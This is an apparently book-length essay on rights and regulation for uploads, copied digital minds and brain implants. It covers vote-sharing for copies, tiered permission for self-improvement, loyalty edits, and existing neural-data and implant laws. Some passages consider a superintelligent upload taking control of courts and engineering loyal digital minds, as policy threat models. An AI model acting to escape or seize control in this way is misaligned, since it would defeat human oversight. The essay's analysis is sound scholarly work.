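Suppose Ines uploads, and the upload and each of its copies make one new copy a week. Their number would double every week, reaching 67 million after 26 weeks and 134 million after 27. In a country with 50 million other voters, they could win any election within six months. Suppose the country spends £500 billion a year on a basic income of £10,000 for each adult. Sharing that budget equally with 134 million copies would leave each person and copy about £2,700 a year, and four weeks later it would leave £228. Jonas would starve on £228 a year, though a program on cheap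 hardware might live comfortably.

The copies would need computers, so real growth might be slower. But each copy could earn money to help pay for the next, and copying once a month instead of once a week would delay the result by less than two years.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that paying people according to how much they would benefit does not help either. The money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year, so the digital mind would get it. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that they confuse one mind that benefits more than any human with many minds that together outweigh humans. Copying Ines raises only the second issue, because no copy has a stronger claim than Jonas does. The problem therefore remains even if everyone agrees that all minds count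 equally.

To find a fair limit, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would soon intervene, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs or by issuing a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, a constitution might make them share their vote with the duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with these powers, they may be for digital minds too.

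A divided vote removes the political motive for copying, since Ines and her copies would share one vote, however many there were. It is also fairer to copies than it would be to children, because each copy remembers agreeing to it. But that memory will count for less as time passes. After twenty years in different jobs and marriages, the copies would be different people, each with less than a hundred-millionth of a vote, and a country where most residents have almost no vote is hardly a democracy. Ines should also share her vote only with copies she agreed to make, or a thief who ran a million stolen copies of her would reduce her to a millionth of a vote. And if the rule covered only exact copies, people could avoid it by making a small change to each one, such as its taste in music, so it would have to cover any mind that someone brings into existence as an adult.

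Requiring a licence to copy oneself would control the number of copies directly, but it would give more power to the government, which could hand licences to its own supporters. It would also stop people who want copies for harmless reasons, such as working on several research projects at once.

An endowment for each copy would protect the welfare budget. If a copy costs £1,000 a year to run and safe investments return 4 per cent, £25,000 would support it indefinitely, and 134 million copies would need about £3.4 trillion. The endowment would also protect the copies, who might earn no more than their running costs, as in Hanson's em economy. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase outdated minds and put newer ones on the same hardware. But an endowment would do little to protect elections. If running costs fell to £10 a year, the endowment would be £250, and a rich candidate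 could add a million voters for £250 million.

The narrowest rule that would work is to require both an endowment and a shared vote, without capping the number of copies. Copies who had lived separately for, say, eighteen years could apply for full votes of their own, up to a yearly limit. Without the limit, all 134 million would qualify at almost the same time. If new votes added at most 1 per cent a year to the electorate, the electorate would take about 70 years to double. Some copies would wait more than a century. That is a serious drawback, and the main defence is that they remember accepting these terms.

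Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say that once people can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a state must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They would also consider limiting the political power of illegal copies, to remove the incentive to make them. Since the copies did not break the law themselves, any such limit should apply only to their votes and leave them protected against deletion and abuse.

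These rules all require officials to know which minds are running on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that searches a machine, reports any crime and then deletes its memories of the search. Its code could be public so that anyone could check it. This would be less intrusive than a human search, provided that people could confirm that the inspector was running the published code.

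*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that the list is too conservative because it extends human rights to a world whose basic categories will not last. The objection is fair for voting, which assumes that officials can count minds. When the couple in Ngo's story merge into one mind, a shared-vote rule could give that mind two votes, so nobody would gain or lose votes by merging. It is much less clear how many votes to give minds that exchange memories every hour.

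Wealth may be easier to share than power. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that benefit far more from each unit, or 99.99 per cent to those minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. They think the last option might give humans over 90 per cent of what they want, because digital minds would make the world so rich. But the human share would match the whole world's wealth today only if total wealth grew 10,000-fold. Humans would also need the digital minds to respect the division. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold it, which means deciding in advance what those minds will want.

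### A person who becomes a superintelligence

Now suppose Ines's upload makes no copies but keeps improving its own mind until it becomes a superintelligence. Anyone who fears an AI with that much power should fear the upload for the same reasons. The danger comes from what a mind can do and what it wants, and having once been human does not guarantee good aims. The upload's aims could also drift through edits that each seemed reasonable at the time.

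Mill's defence of liberty does not cover this case. In "Applications", the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he says the state should respect people's freedom in their own concerns but keep "a vigilant control" over any power it lets them hold over others.

Ines's defenders could reply that she is not a stranger. Hughes trusts enhanced humans more than machine minds because they have families and obligations, and thirty years as a decent lawyer is a better record than any new AI has. That is a good reason to prefer her to an untested machine, but she built that record while other people could stop her.

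Under one possible system of tiered permission, people could make any change within the existing human range without asking. To go well beyond it, they would need independent tests, a pause between steps and a reliable way to reverse the changes. Nobody could make a change that would let them overpower everyone else until others had the means to stop them.

The tiers should depend on things inspectors can measure, such as speed of thought and access to weapons or power grids, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than brains. If an inspector took a week to review the behaviour of a mind running 1,000 times faster, that mind would have 19 years to prepare, so permission has to come before the change.

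The obvious complaint is that this forbids the changes people like Ines care about most, and leaves the decision to officials who cannot understand the minds they are judging. Worse, officials could refuse everyone else and then upgrade themselves.

Tiers would defeat the freedom they regulate if their ceiling were fixed, because anything above it would be permanently banned. A capacity is dangerous only relative to what other people can defend against, so the ceiling should rise as defences improve. If it doubled every two years, someone who wanted to think 1,000 times faster would have to wait about 20 years. That is a long delay, but it would matter less to an upload that does not age.

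Bostrom and Shulman propose extra restrictions on dangerous AI during a critical period, until law enforcement can cope with it. Restrictions on people making themselves superintelligent should be temporary too, lapsing unless a legislature renews them on new evidence. Bostrom and Shulman also want several groups in society to control AI security forces jointly, to prevent coups. Licences for the highest tier need joint control for the same reason, and officials should face the same limit as everyone else.

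The upload could do harm even if it never acted on the outside world. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a powerful mind could create conscious beings within its own thoughts and abuse them, which they call "mind crime". They think regulators may need to monitor private thought to prevent it. Such monitoring conflicts with cognitive liberty, which is easiest to defend when thinking hurts nobody else. Any monitoring should apply only to minds that can contain other minds, so that nobody can use it as an excuse to inspect Jonas's thoughts.

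### What may parents decide for a child?

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. Small children cannot yet use some adult rights, but other people can still violate those rights in advance. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down the street, but cutting off its legs would violate its right to do so later. Adults must hold such rights in trust until the child can use them.

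Suppose a memory implant has to be fitted before the age of five because it works only in a brain that grows up with it. Either choice the parents make seems to violate Feinberg's right to an open future, since accepting the implant means their child can never be an unaltered adult, and refusing it means the child can never have that kind of memory.

Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, distinguishes three readings of the right. The strong reading requires parents to leave as many options open as possible, the moderate reading requires them to leave a reasonable range, and the weak reading requires only that they let the child develop into an adult who can make decisions.

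The strong reading would favour the implant if it opened more careers than it closed, and would then favour every other early upgrade that did the same. Millum thinks the strong reading would require too much of parents anyway. In one of his examples, a sect admits only people who were baptised as babies, and a father declines to have his daughter baptised. In another, a mother takes a job in a city where her son's new school has no music lessons. Both parents close off options, but neither seems to violate their child's rights.

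Millum finds the moderate reading more plausible, but he points out that it needs some other standard to determine which options matter, so the right adds nothing to that standard. He also rejects the inference from adults to children, because respecting autonomy means respecting what a person decides now, and a baby has not decided anything.

He is right that the phrase settles few disputes, but even the weak reading rules out some choices. Parents may not alter a toddler's brain to make the child love their religion, or leave a child unable to run their own life as an adult. Habermas feared that people whose parents chose their genes would not feel they were the authors of their own lives, and altering a toddler's brain in this way would make that loss worse. Mill thought the state should make parents educate their children up to a certain standard, and he complained that people treated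 a man's children as literally part of him.

### The Amish and *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

The Amish, a Christian group who travel by horse and buggy, have long raised children without technology that their neighbours use. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts their number in North America at 421,200.

Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16. Three fathers from Amish churches took their children out at 14 and 15, and a county court fined each father $5. In 1972 the US Supreme Court sided with the fathers by six votes to one. In the opinion excerpted in Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the majority reasoned that one or two more years of school would add little, because Amish children learned practical work at home. The state argued that children who later left the Amish would be unprepared. The court called this highly speculative and said there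 was no specific evidence of people leaving.

Many did leave. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, used a 1993 directory to trace the adult children of one Ohio settlement. About 30 per cent of those born between 1928 and 1937 had left, compared with about 17 per cent of those born between 1938 and 1947, who were 24 to 34 when the court ruled, and about 5 per cent of those born between 1958 and 1967. Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, notes that Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result, pointed out that many Amish children left and had to make their way in the wider world.

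About 85 per cent of people born Amish stay Amish, the researcher Cory Anderson told Penn State. They may stay because they like the life or because they cannot face any other, and there is evidence for both. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that fewer than 6 per cent leave the more traditional groups, while about half leave the most progressive. The sociologist Donald Kraybill suggests that strict rules can make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. But in one Ohio settlement, the share of men who farmed fell from 31 to 17 per cent between 1973 and 1993, and more of them worked alongside outsiders. Greksa and Korbin were surprised to find that fewer young people left as their contact with outsiders grew.

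The timing of the decision matters too. Amish people decide in late adolescence or early adulthood whether to be baptized into the church. Those who never join lose some contact and support, but those who join and then leave face shunning, which often cuts them off from their families completely. Someone who wants to leave therefore has good reason to do so before baptism.

An ordinary upbringing also closes off some ways of life. Anderson found only 154 outsiders who had joined the Amish in 70 or 80 years. Because almost nobody raised outside takes up Amish life, a child at a modern school gains many options but effectively loses that one. Similarly, a child who grows up with an implant may never really be able to choose an unaltered life, even if a surgeon could remove the device.

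Justice William Douglas partly dissented because the court had considered only the interests of the parents and the state. Oyez Oyez Oh Yay explains that he accepted the result for Frieda Yoder, who had testified about her own views, but not for the other two children, who had not testified. He was right that teenagers should have a say, but asking for a child's views does not help when the child is four.

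Two features of the case make it a poor precedent for implants. A person who leaves the Amish at 20 can still make up two years of missed school, but no one can get an implant at 20 if it had to be in place before the age of five. The court also protected the fathers only because their reasons were religious. It said a personal and philosophical rejection of modern values, like Henry David Thoreau's retreat to Walden Pond, would not have been enough. Jonas's reasons for staying unaltered might be like Thoreau's, and they deserve as much respect as religious ones.

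A narrow rule would be to let the child decide as an adult if a device works as well at 18 as at 5. If it works only in early childhood, parents should be free to accept or refuse it, with two exceptions. They should not accept a device that would lock in the child's beliefs, or refuse one the child would need to live independently. No healthy child needs an implant for that today, but if one ever did, refusing it would be like refusing to teach a child to read. Keeping courts, banks and hospitals usable by people with unaided brains would help keep implants from becoming necessary, and so would also protect parents who want to raise unaltered children.

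### Edits that prevent second thoughts

Suppose a company offers Ines a fortune to accept an edit that would make her permanently loyal to it. Or a clinic offers to make her permanently delighted with her life, whatever happens, so that she would never want to change it.

Part of Mill's case against letting people give up their freedom by selling themselves into slavery concerns evidence. Society leaves people's choices alone partly because choosing something suggests that it is good for them, or at least bearable. Someone who stays in a job they could leave keeps providing that evidence, but a slave does not, because a slave cannot leave. Ines would not provide it after either edit, because she would say she was content however badly things were going.

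But a state can defeat a slavery contract by refusing to enforce it. An edit needs no enforcement, so the state would have to stop the clinic from performing it. Mill's chapter gives some support for this, because it allows restrictions on sellers who profit from people's excesses, such as alcohol dealers, without punishing the buyers.

Gerald Dworkin generalized Mill's argument into the principle that society may restrict people for their own good only to preserve a wider range of freedom for them. He used it to defend seat-belt laws. Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, thinks autonomy matters more than freedom. He distinguishes shallow autonomy, making one's own choices, from deep autonomy, being a person who rules themselves. A state may sometimes limit shallow autonomy to protect deep autonomy. This distinction accounts for the loyalty edit better than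 Dworkin's principle does. The company's money might give Ines more options, so the principle might not rule the edit out. But she would choose among those options for the company's sake, and she could never decide to stop.

Critics have accused Mill of contradicting himself, since he otherwise opposes protecting adults from their own choices. Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, slavery, and Mill's critique of paternalism*, replies that Mill's position is consistently utilitarian because he links autonomy closely to utility. Some libertarians would reject the limit because they believe people who own themselves may sell themselves. *Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery* describes a paper by "J. Philmore" that morally equates selling oneself with taking a job. The opposing view is that some rights are inalienable, so nobody may treat a person as a thing even with that person's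 consent.

Death is a harder objection, because many legal systems let adults refuse life-saving treatment, which ends all their future choices. Richard Doerflinger, whom Sneddon criticises, used the ban on selling oneself to argue against assisted suicide. But death does not leave a person in someone else's power, whereas a loyal Ines would go on living and the company could use her. Permanent bliss does not give anyone that power either, and a dying patient in pain might reasonably want it, so the case for forbidding bliss is weaker than the case for forbidding engineered loyalty.

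Some permanent edits are also useful. Bostrom and Shulman mention using them to break addictions and keep promises. A man who removes his craving for alcohol can still ask whether that was wise. The dangerous edits are those that remove a person's wish to reverse them.

Clinics should therefore not sell self-protecting edits to healthy people unless the edits expire. An edit might lapse for a month each year so that the person could decide with an unedited mind whether to renew it. Mill mentions a similar proposal by Wilhelm von Humboldt that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time. Expiry would not make engineered loyalty safe, though. Mill also objected to the indentured labour contracts of his day, and a year of devotion is long enough for a company to take someone's savings or a party to take their vote. The law should forbid selling or requiring edits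 that create loyalty to a particular person, company, party or government.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a saved earlier version of an upload could observe the effects of an edit and then approve or veto it. The earlier version might notice a loss that the edited mind could not. But it would probably be conscious, so somebody would have to provide for it afterwards. An unlimited veto would also let Ines at 40 control Ines at 400, so the veto should end after a fixed trial period.

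Nobody can ask a new mind for consent before creating it. Creating the large majority of minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe, which want to protect humans, would mean engineering loyalty on an enormous scale. They reply that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral starting point to respect, and that a light preference for respecting humans need not cause inner conflict. This defence is reasonable if the minds can still question that preference. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent gives little protection when somebody has engineered it, because one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a vast exploited workforce.

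### Becoming and doing

A free society should restrict what people may do before it restricts what they may become. A limit on conduct takes effect when someone acts, and it can be the same for everyone. Restricting what people may become means limiting those who have done nothing wrong, on the basis of a prediction, and enforcement may require officials to inspect bodies or minds.

A rule that copies must share a vote restricts only what they may do, as would a law against hacking elections. Bostrom and Shulman use campaign finance as a model for adapting rights to superhuman abilities. The law lets people be billionaires but may limit what they spend on politics. In the same way, Ines could be more persuasive than anyone alive, but the law could forbid her to hold private conversations with every voter at once.

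Rules about conduct need someone who can enforce them. As with doping, the smaller the chance of catching an offender, the larger the penalty has to be to deter them. A superintelligence might push that chance so close to zero that no realistic penalty would be large enough. Other minds might not fear the penalty. Bostrom and Shulman expect that some groups of minds could be willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, so the law might have to punish their creators instead.

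Limiting what people may become is justified when a rule about conduct would come too late. Nobody could punish a superintelligence that had taken control of the courts, and fining a clinic that had removed Ines's ability to change her mind would not restore it. Her memory implant does not justify such a limit, because if she used it to memorise clients' secrets and sell them, a court could punish her as it would any other lawyer.

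## What does the law protect now?

A surgeon who put a memory implant into Jonas against his will would be committing a crime almost anywhere. The law is much less clear about pressure short of force, such as an employer promoting only people with implants. Ines needs an approved device, a willing surgeon and the money to pay for them, and a right to be left alone will not get her any of these.

### Integrity and private life in Europe

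Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity. In medicine and biology, it requires free and informed consent and forbids eugenic practices and reproductive cloning. The Charter binds EU institutions, but member states only when they apply EU law. Jonas could use it to challenge an EU regulation, but usually not to sue his employer. In 1998, before the Charter existed, the Netherlands asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul a directive on biotechnology patents, partly on grounds of human dignity and integrity. In 2001 the court agreed that it had to protect both, but it upheld the directive.

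The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, has produced more results. Its Article 8 protects private life, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg takes to include physical and psychological integrity. People who lose in their national courts can bring a case against their government in the Strasbourg court. In *Pindo Mulla v Spain* (2024), doctors had given blood to a Jehovah's Witness during emergency surgery although she had refused transfusions in writing. The court found against Spain because the judge who authorised the treatment had acted on incomplete information about her wishes.

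The European Court of Human Rights has also ruled on pressure from governments. France used to change a transgender person's recorded sex only if the person had undergone sterilisation or a treatment very likely to cause it. In 2017 the court held that this violated Article 8, because people had to give up their physical integrity to have their identity recognised. Jonas could cite that ruling if his government made his licence to practise law depend on an implant.

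However, in *Vavřička v Czech Republic* (2021), the court let the Czech authorities fine a father and keep unvaccinated children out of nursery school, since vaccination also protects other people. A government might defend a compulsory implant in the same way. The comparison would be weak for a memory implant, because Jonas's forgetfulness can't spread to other people, but stronger for compulsory moral enhancement, which its supporters say would prevent mass killing.

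The Oviedo Convention of 1997, a Council of Europe treaty on biomedicine, requires free and informed consent to any intervention in the health field and lets people withdraw it at any time. It also allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, which is one of the few binding rules against enhancement itself. About thirty states have ratified the treaty, but Britain and Germany have never signed it. National courts enforce it. Nobody can complain to the European Court of Human Rights about a breach of the Oviedo Convention alone, although the court uses it to interpret Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

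### Who may keep a recording of your brain?

In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that reads the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Emotiv stored the recordings in its cloud, and Girardi could not export them without a paid licence. He sued and lost in the Santiago appeal court, but won in the Supreme Court in August 2023. The court held that Emotiv needed specific consent in advance to use recordings for research, even if it anonymised them. It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset. Girardi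 got a remedy against a private foreign company within months, but only for his own recordings.

EU law is vaguer about brain data. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards an EU Neurotechnology Strategy* explains that under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, a brain recording may count as health or biometric data in some cases but often has no special status outside medicine. The Rathenau Instituut (2025), a Dutch research institute, found it unclear whether Dutch, EU and international rules protect people enough now that companies sell headsets anyone can use.

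The EU's AI Act is more definite about workplaces and schools, where it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. But the Act does not count tiredness as an emotion, so the ban does not stop a haulage firm from using headbands to check whether its drivers are tired.

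In the United States, at least four states have extended privacy law to neural data, and their definitions differ. Colorado requires consent only when a company uses the data, or intends to use it, to identify someone. California lets consumers limit what companies do with the data. Connecticut covers only the central nervous system, so a wristband that reads nerves in the arm falls outside its law. Montana added neural data to its law on genetic privacy. People mostly cannot sue under these laws and have to rely on state officials to enforce them. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a bill in Congress, the MIND Act of 2025, would have the Federal Trade Commission study what rules neural data needs.

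### Refusing a device at work

California has gone further for employees. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work, listed in Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). One of them, Assembly Bill 1883, forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools that infer emotions or collect neural data. Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026) reports that the law defines neural data as information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system. This definition is broader than Connecticut's. The ban starts on 1 January 2027, with exceptions for safety and for some federally regulated defence and aerospace work. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) says few Californians have used neurotechnology, so legislators acted before most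 employers had adopted it.

The ban would help a worker under pressure to wear a supposedly optional headband, because the employer could not use the headband for monitoring at all. It would not help Jonas if his rivals bought implants privately and worked faster.

Some states have older laws that protect refusal more directly. In 2006 Wisconsin made it illegal to require anyone to have a microchip implanted, with a penalty of up to $10,000 a day. Legislators were thinking of identification chips the size of a grain of rice. Voluntary implants remained legal, and in 2017 Three Square Market, a Wisconsin company, offered chips to its staff. Dozens accepted and used them to open doors and buy snacks.

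California's version, passed in 2007, is better because it defines compulsion broadly. An employer breaks the law by making a job, promotion or other benefit depend on accepting an implanted identification device. So does anyone who uses other means that would make a reasonable person give in. The victim can sue for damages. This is the closest existing law comes to banning indirect coercion. But it covers only devices that can transmit personal information. A wireless brain implant might qualify, but a judge would have to stretch the law to cover a sealed memory implant. Indiana's 2020 law avoids this problem by covering devices in general, and it also stops employers from reserving extra pay for people who accept one.

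No court has seriously tested any of these laws, so nobody knows how judges would treat an employer who didn't require implants but always promoted people who had them.

Beverly Butcher, a coal miner, used a different route, a law against religious discrimination. He had worked for more than 35 years at a mine in West Virginia when its owner, Consol Energy, introduced a hand scanner to record attendance. The scanner did not enter his body, but he refused to use it because he believed it would associate him with the Mark of the Beast in the Book of Revelation. The company had let two workers with injured hands type in a number instead, but would not let Butcher do the same, and he retired. A jury found in his favour, and in 2017 a federal appeal court upheld an award of nearly $587,000. If Jonas just preferred his brain as it was, he would have no such claim because his objection would not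 be religious, which is much the same reason that Thoreau would have lost in *Yoder*.

### The Swiss right to a life offline

In June 2023, about 94 per cent of voters in the canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to digital integrity. It includes online security, protection against abusive use of personal data, a right to be forgotten and a right to a life offline. In November 2024, more than 91 per cent of voters in Neuchâtel approved a similar right.

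The right to a life offline could matter most to unaltered people, because it protects access to services that disappear once most people stop needing them. A resident of Geneva who has no smartphone can argue that the canton must still accept a paper form. Someone without an implant might one day argue that a court must not expect lawyers to read a thousand pages in a minute. But the right mainly binds cantonal and local authorities, so banks, airlines and most employers remain free to stop offering offline services, and federal law overrides it. Courts have had little time to decide how much inconvenience an authority may impose on someone who stays offline.

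### Can a soldier refuse?

Armies have strong reasons to want augmented staff, and they have unusual power to give orders. *Warfare at the speed of thought* (Gielas, 2025) reports that countries including the United States and China are already field-testing brain-computer interfaces.

American law has no general rule on whether soldiers may refuse enhancement, but it has rules on drugs. Military doctors need a soldier's consent to give an experimental drug, or an approved drug for an unapproved use. The president can waive this for a particular operation by deciding in writing that asking for consent is not in the interests of national security. In 2003 a federal judge used the rule to halt compulsory anthrax vaccination, because the Food and Drug Administration had not properly approved the vaccine against inhaled anthrax. The agency later approved it for that purpose, and the Pentagon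 made it compulsory again for many troops. Soldiers who refuse an approved vaccine can be discharged, as more than 8,000 were for refusing the Covid vaccine before Congress ended the requirement.

Brain implants would probably follow the same course. They are experimental today, and the Pentagon generally needs informed consent before it can pay for research on people. That protection would matter much less once regulators approved an implant. The rule about unapproved uses refers to drugs, not devices, so it is unclear whether it would protect a healthy pilot from an order to accept an implant approved for paralysed patients.

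A formal right to refuse may offer little protection. The US Air Force has given pilots dextroamphetamine, a stimulant, to keep them alert on long missions. Pilots signed a form stating that taking it was voluntary, but the form also warned that a commander could treat a pilot who declined as unfit to fly the mission. Pilots could refuse, but at some risk to their careers.

Armed forces can manage without compulsion. Britain has kept the anthrax vaccine voluntary for its troops since the 1990s. International law gives captured enemies clearer protection than an army's own members. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids medical procedures that a prisoner's health does not call for, and it lets prisoners refuse any surgery. It has no comparable rules for a state's own soldiers, though human rights treaties still apply to them.

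Lloyd and Lambert (2026), in *Neurotechnology & the law*, find profound gaps in the law on who is responsible for what an enhanced soldier does. If a soldier acts on a signal from an implant, the soldier, the commander and the manufacturer could each blame the others. Refusing an implant would then protect people from legal as well as medical danger. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports that scientists worry AI may become able to track troops' mental states, and even their inner speech, before anyone can keep that information safe. William Boothby, a retired British air commodore, has written a book on this area of law, and a series of commentaries on it, including one reposted in EuropeSays' *The Law on Brain Technologies in Warfare Series* (2026), had reached the topic of human rights law by December 2026.

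### Recommendations without penalties

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and it advises against giving children and young people neurotechnology for anything but treatment. It also warns against using these devices to monitor employees' productivity, and insists on explicit consent. Governments are supposed to submit the text to their own authorities and report on progress, but they face no penalty if they do nothing else. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the first international standard on the subject in 2019, which is not binding either.

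Soft law can still help. California's ban on collecting neural data at work goes in the direction UNESCO recommended, and judges sometimes cite soft law when a treaty is vague. But Jonas could not sue on the basis of a recommendation alone.

Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) describes a report in which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, makes more specific proposals about criminal justice. He recommends that states prohibit compulsory brain-based lie detection, devices that claim to read thoughts or memories, and neuromodulation, which means altering the activity of the nervous system. He also recommends that any use of neurotechnology in a justice setting require consent that the person can withdraw. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) cites the report's warning that signals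 from a gaming headset could become evidence against the person who wore it.

These proposals go beyond some current law. In *Sell v United States* (2003), the US Supreme Court allowed the government, under strict conditions, to forcibly give antipsychotic drugs to a mentally ill defendant so that he could stand trial. The treatment must be medically appropriate, and less intrusive methods must be unlikely to work. So even in a country with strong rights, a court can already order a change to someone's mind. A ban on compulsory neuromodulation would not cover these drugs unless a state wrote it broadly.

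### Would new rights add anything?

Ienca and Andorno's 2017 paper proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental integrity, mental privacy and psychological continuity. Mental privacy would protect information about the mind from unauthorised access. Psychological continuity would stop other people from altering someone's personality or sense of identity without consent. Yuste's group lists five rights, which overlap with these on mental privacy and personal identity and add free will, fair access to augmentation and protection from biased algorithms.

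Critics such as Bublitz reply that most of this is already law. International treaties protect privacy and bodily integrity, and they treat freedom of thought as absolute, meaning no public interest can justify overriding it. These critics argue that inventing new rights suggests the old ones do not cover the brain and makes rights in general seem less important. The UN Human Rights Council also seems to favour relying on existing law. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the council has asked its advisory committee for guidelines on how existing human rights law should apply to neurotechnology.

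The Emotiv case gives the critics some support. A European court could probably have ordered the company to delete Girardi's recordings under ordinary data protection law, even if the constitution didn't mention brains. But freedom of thought is much less useful in practice than it sounds. Courts have rarely had to decide what counts as interfering with a thought, so a lawyer advising Jonas would have few rulings to rely on. A law that names a device settles such questions in advance.

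Rita Leggett's case is harder for the critics to answer. Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to give it up, although she and her husband had tried to buy it. Existing rights would have protected her from an unwanted implant, but they gave her no clear way to keep this one. Ienca has argued that removing such a device could violate human rights, and a right to psychological continuity would give that argument a legal basis. That right would still have to oblige somebody to maintain the device after the company had closed.

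Neither list deals fully with merging. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, written by a group that advises the European Commission on ethics, points out that systems combining AI with neurotechnology can infer a mental state, adapt to it and influence it in a continuous loop. Data rules mostly control how companies collect and use each recording. If an AI had been adjusting Ines's attention every few seconds for years, deleting the recordings would not restore the habits she had before. The group wants regulators to oversee the whole system, including the models, cloud services and business practices.

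### What RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations recommend

Nexithon Technologies lists the nine recommendations that RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations made in their November 2026 report. Under the recommendations, rules would apply to each use of a brain-computer interface rather than each type of device. Regulators should ask which capability the use affects, who benefits, who carries the risk and whether people can genuinely refuse. Using a headset to help a stroke patient return to surgery could pass easily, but using the same headset on a whole class of schoolchildren might fail on the last question.

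The other recommendations are to protect the right to refuse, address equity early, protect neural data, promote reversibility, hold makers accountable throughout a device's life, coordinate regulators, watch for technical and market changes, and consider what the public will accept. According to the report, refusal is hardest in schools, workplaces and the armed forces, because one side has power over the other.

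The report also identifies three problems that no current framework handles: coercion in competitive settings, the governance of neural data, and accountability throughout a device's life. Leggett's implant illustrates the accountability problem. Medical device rules cover safety, and data protection rules cover consent, but neither covers pressure on workers to accept an optional device. Anti-discrimination law does not yet distinguish between augmented and unaltered people, and the report recommends that legislators settle this before a two-tier workforce develops.

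Nexithon Technologies thinks the urgent gap is in monitoring, not augmentation, because employers are already testing fatigue monitors in aviation and mining, while the report names no employer, school or military unit that uses an interface for enhancement. Its view is right for the next few years. Rules against monitoring are fairly easy to write, and California has written one, but no rule yet covers employers who reward faster workers without monitoring their brains.

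The Centre's separate white paper on EU strategy deals mostly with data and products. It proposes amending the GDPR to give brain data stronger protection and creating a lighter set of rules for wellness devices, whose makers now often avoid medical regulation by making no medical claims. Makers would have to label their products clearly and would face tighter limits on claims about health benefits. A task force within the Commission would check how well existing laws handle new uses. These measures would do more for people who buy a headset than for people who don't want one, although the paper lists protection of cognitive liberty among its aims.

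### Which freedoms have a remedy?

| Protection | Whom it binds | What a person can do about a breach | Which options it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Charter, Article 3 | EU bodies, and states applying EU law | Ask a court to set the measure aside | Staying unaltered; consent to medical changes |
| European Convention, Article 8 | 46 states | Go to national courts, then Strasbourg | Staying unaltered; some choices to change |
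| Oviedo Convention | About thirty states | Go to national courts | Staying unaltered; forbids genetic augmentation |
| Chile's constitution | The state and companies | Bring a quick constitutional action | Anyone whose brain a device records |
| US neural data laws | Mostly companies | Complain to state officials | Augmented or merged people, and headset users |
| California's implant law | Anyone in the state | Sue for damages | Staying unaltered |
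| Geneva's digital integrity | Mainly public authorities | Challenge an official decision | Staying unaltered, through a life offline |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Nobody, in a binding way | Nothing directly | Users of neurotechnology, and people who decline it |

The law gives the strongest remedies to people who refuse a physical intervention. Control over brain data is the next best protected, though outside Chile that protection often depends on an official deciding to act. Rights to cognitive liberty and psychological continuity exist mainly in proposals and recommendations.

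No law gives Ines a right to augmentation. In *Hristozov v Bulgaria* (2012), people with terminal cancer asked the Strasbourg court for access to an experimental drug and lost by four votes to three. Ines, a healthy lawyer, would probably have an even weaker claim to an untested implant. Some legislators have made access easier. A 2025 Montana law lets licensed clinics offer treatments that have passed only early safety trials, but it does not oblige any manufacturer to supply them. American doctors can generally use an approved device for other purposes, so Ines may have a better chance if regulators approve a memory implant for dementia, though she would still have to find a surgeon and pay for the operation.

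Jonas has some protection from indirect coercion when someone requires an implant as a condition, as California's law and the French sterilisation case show, but almost none when he loses to people who perform better. A court would probably find him healthy and let his employer prefer someone faster, even if nearly everyone else had an implant. American disability law compares a person's abilities with those of most people in the general population, but it also requires an impairment, and an ordinary memory isn't one.

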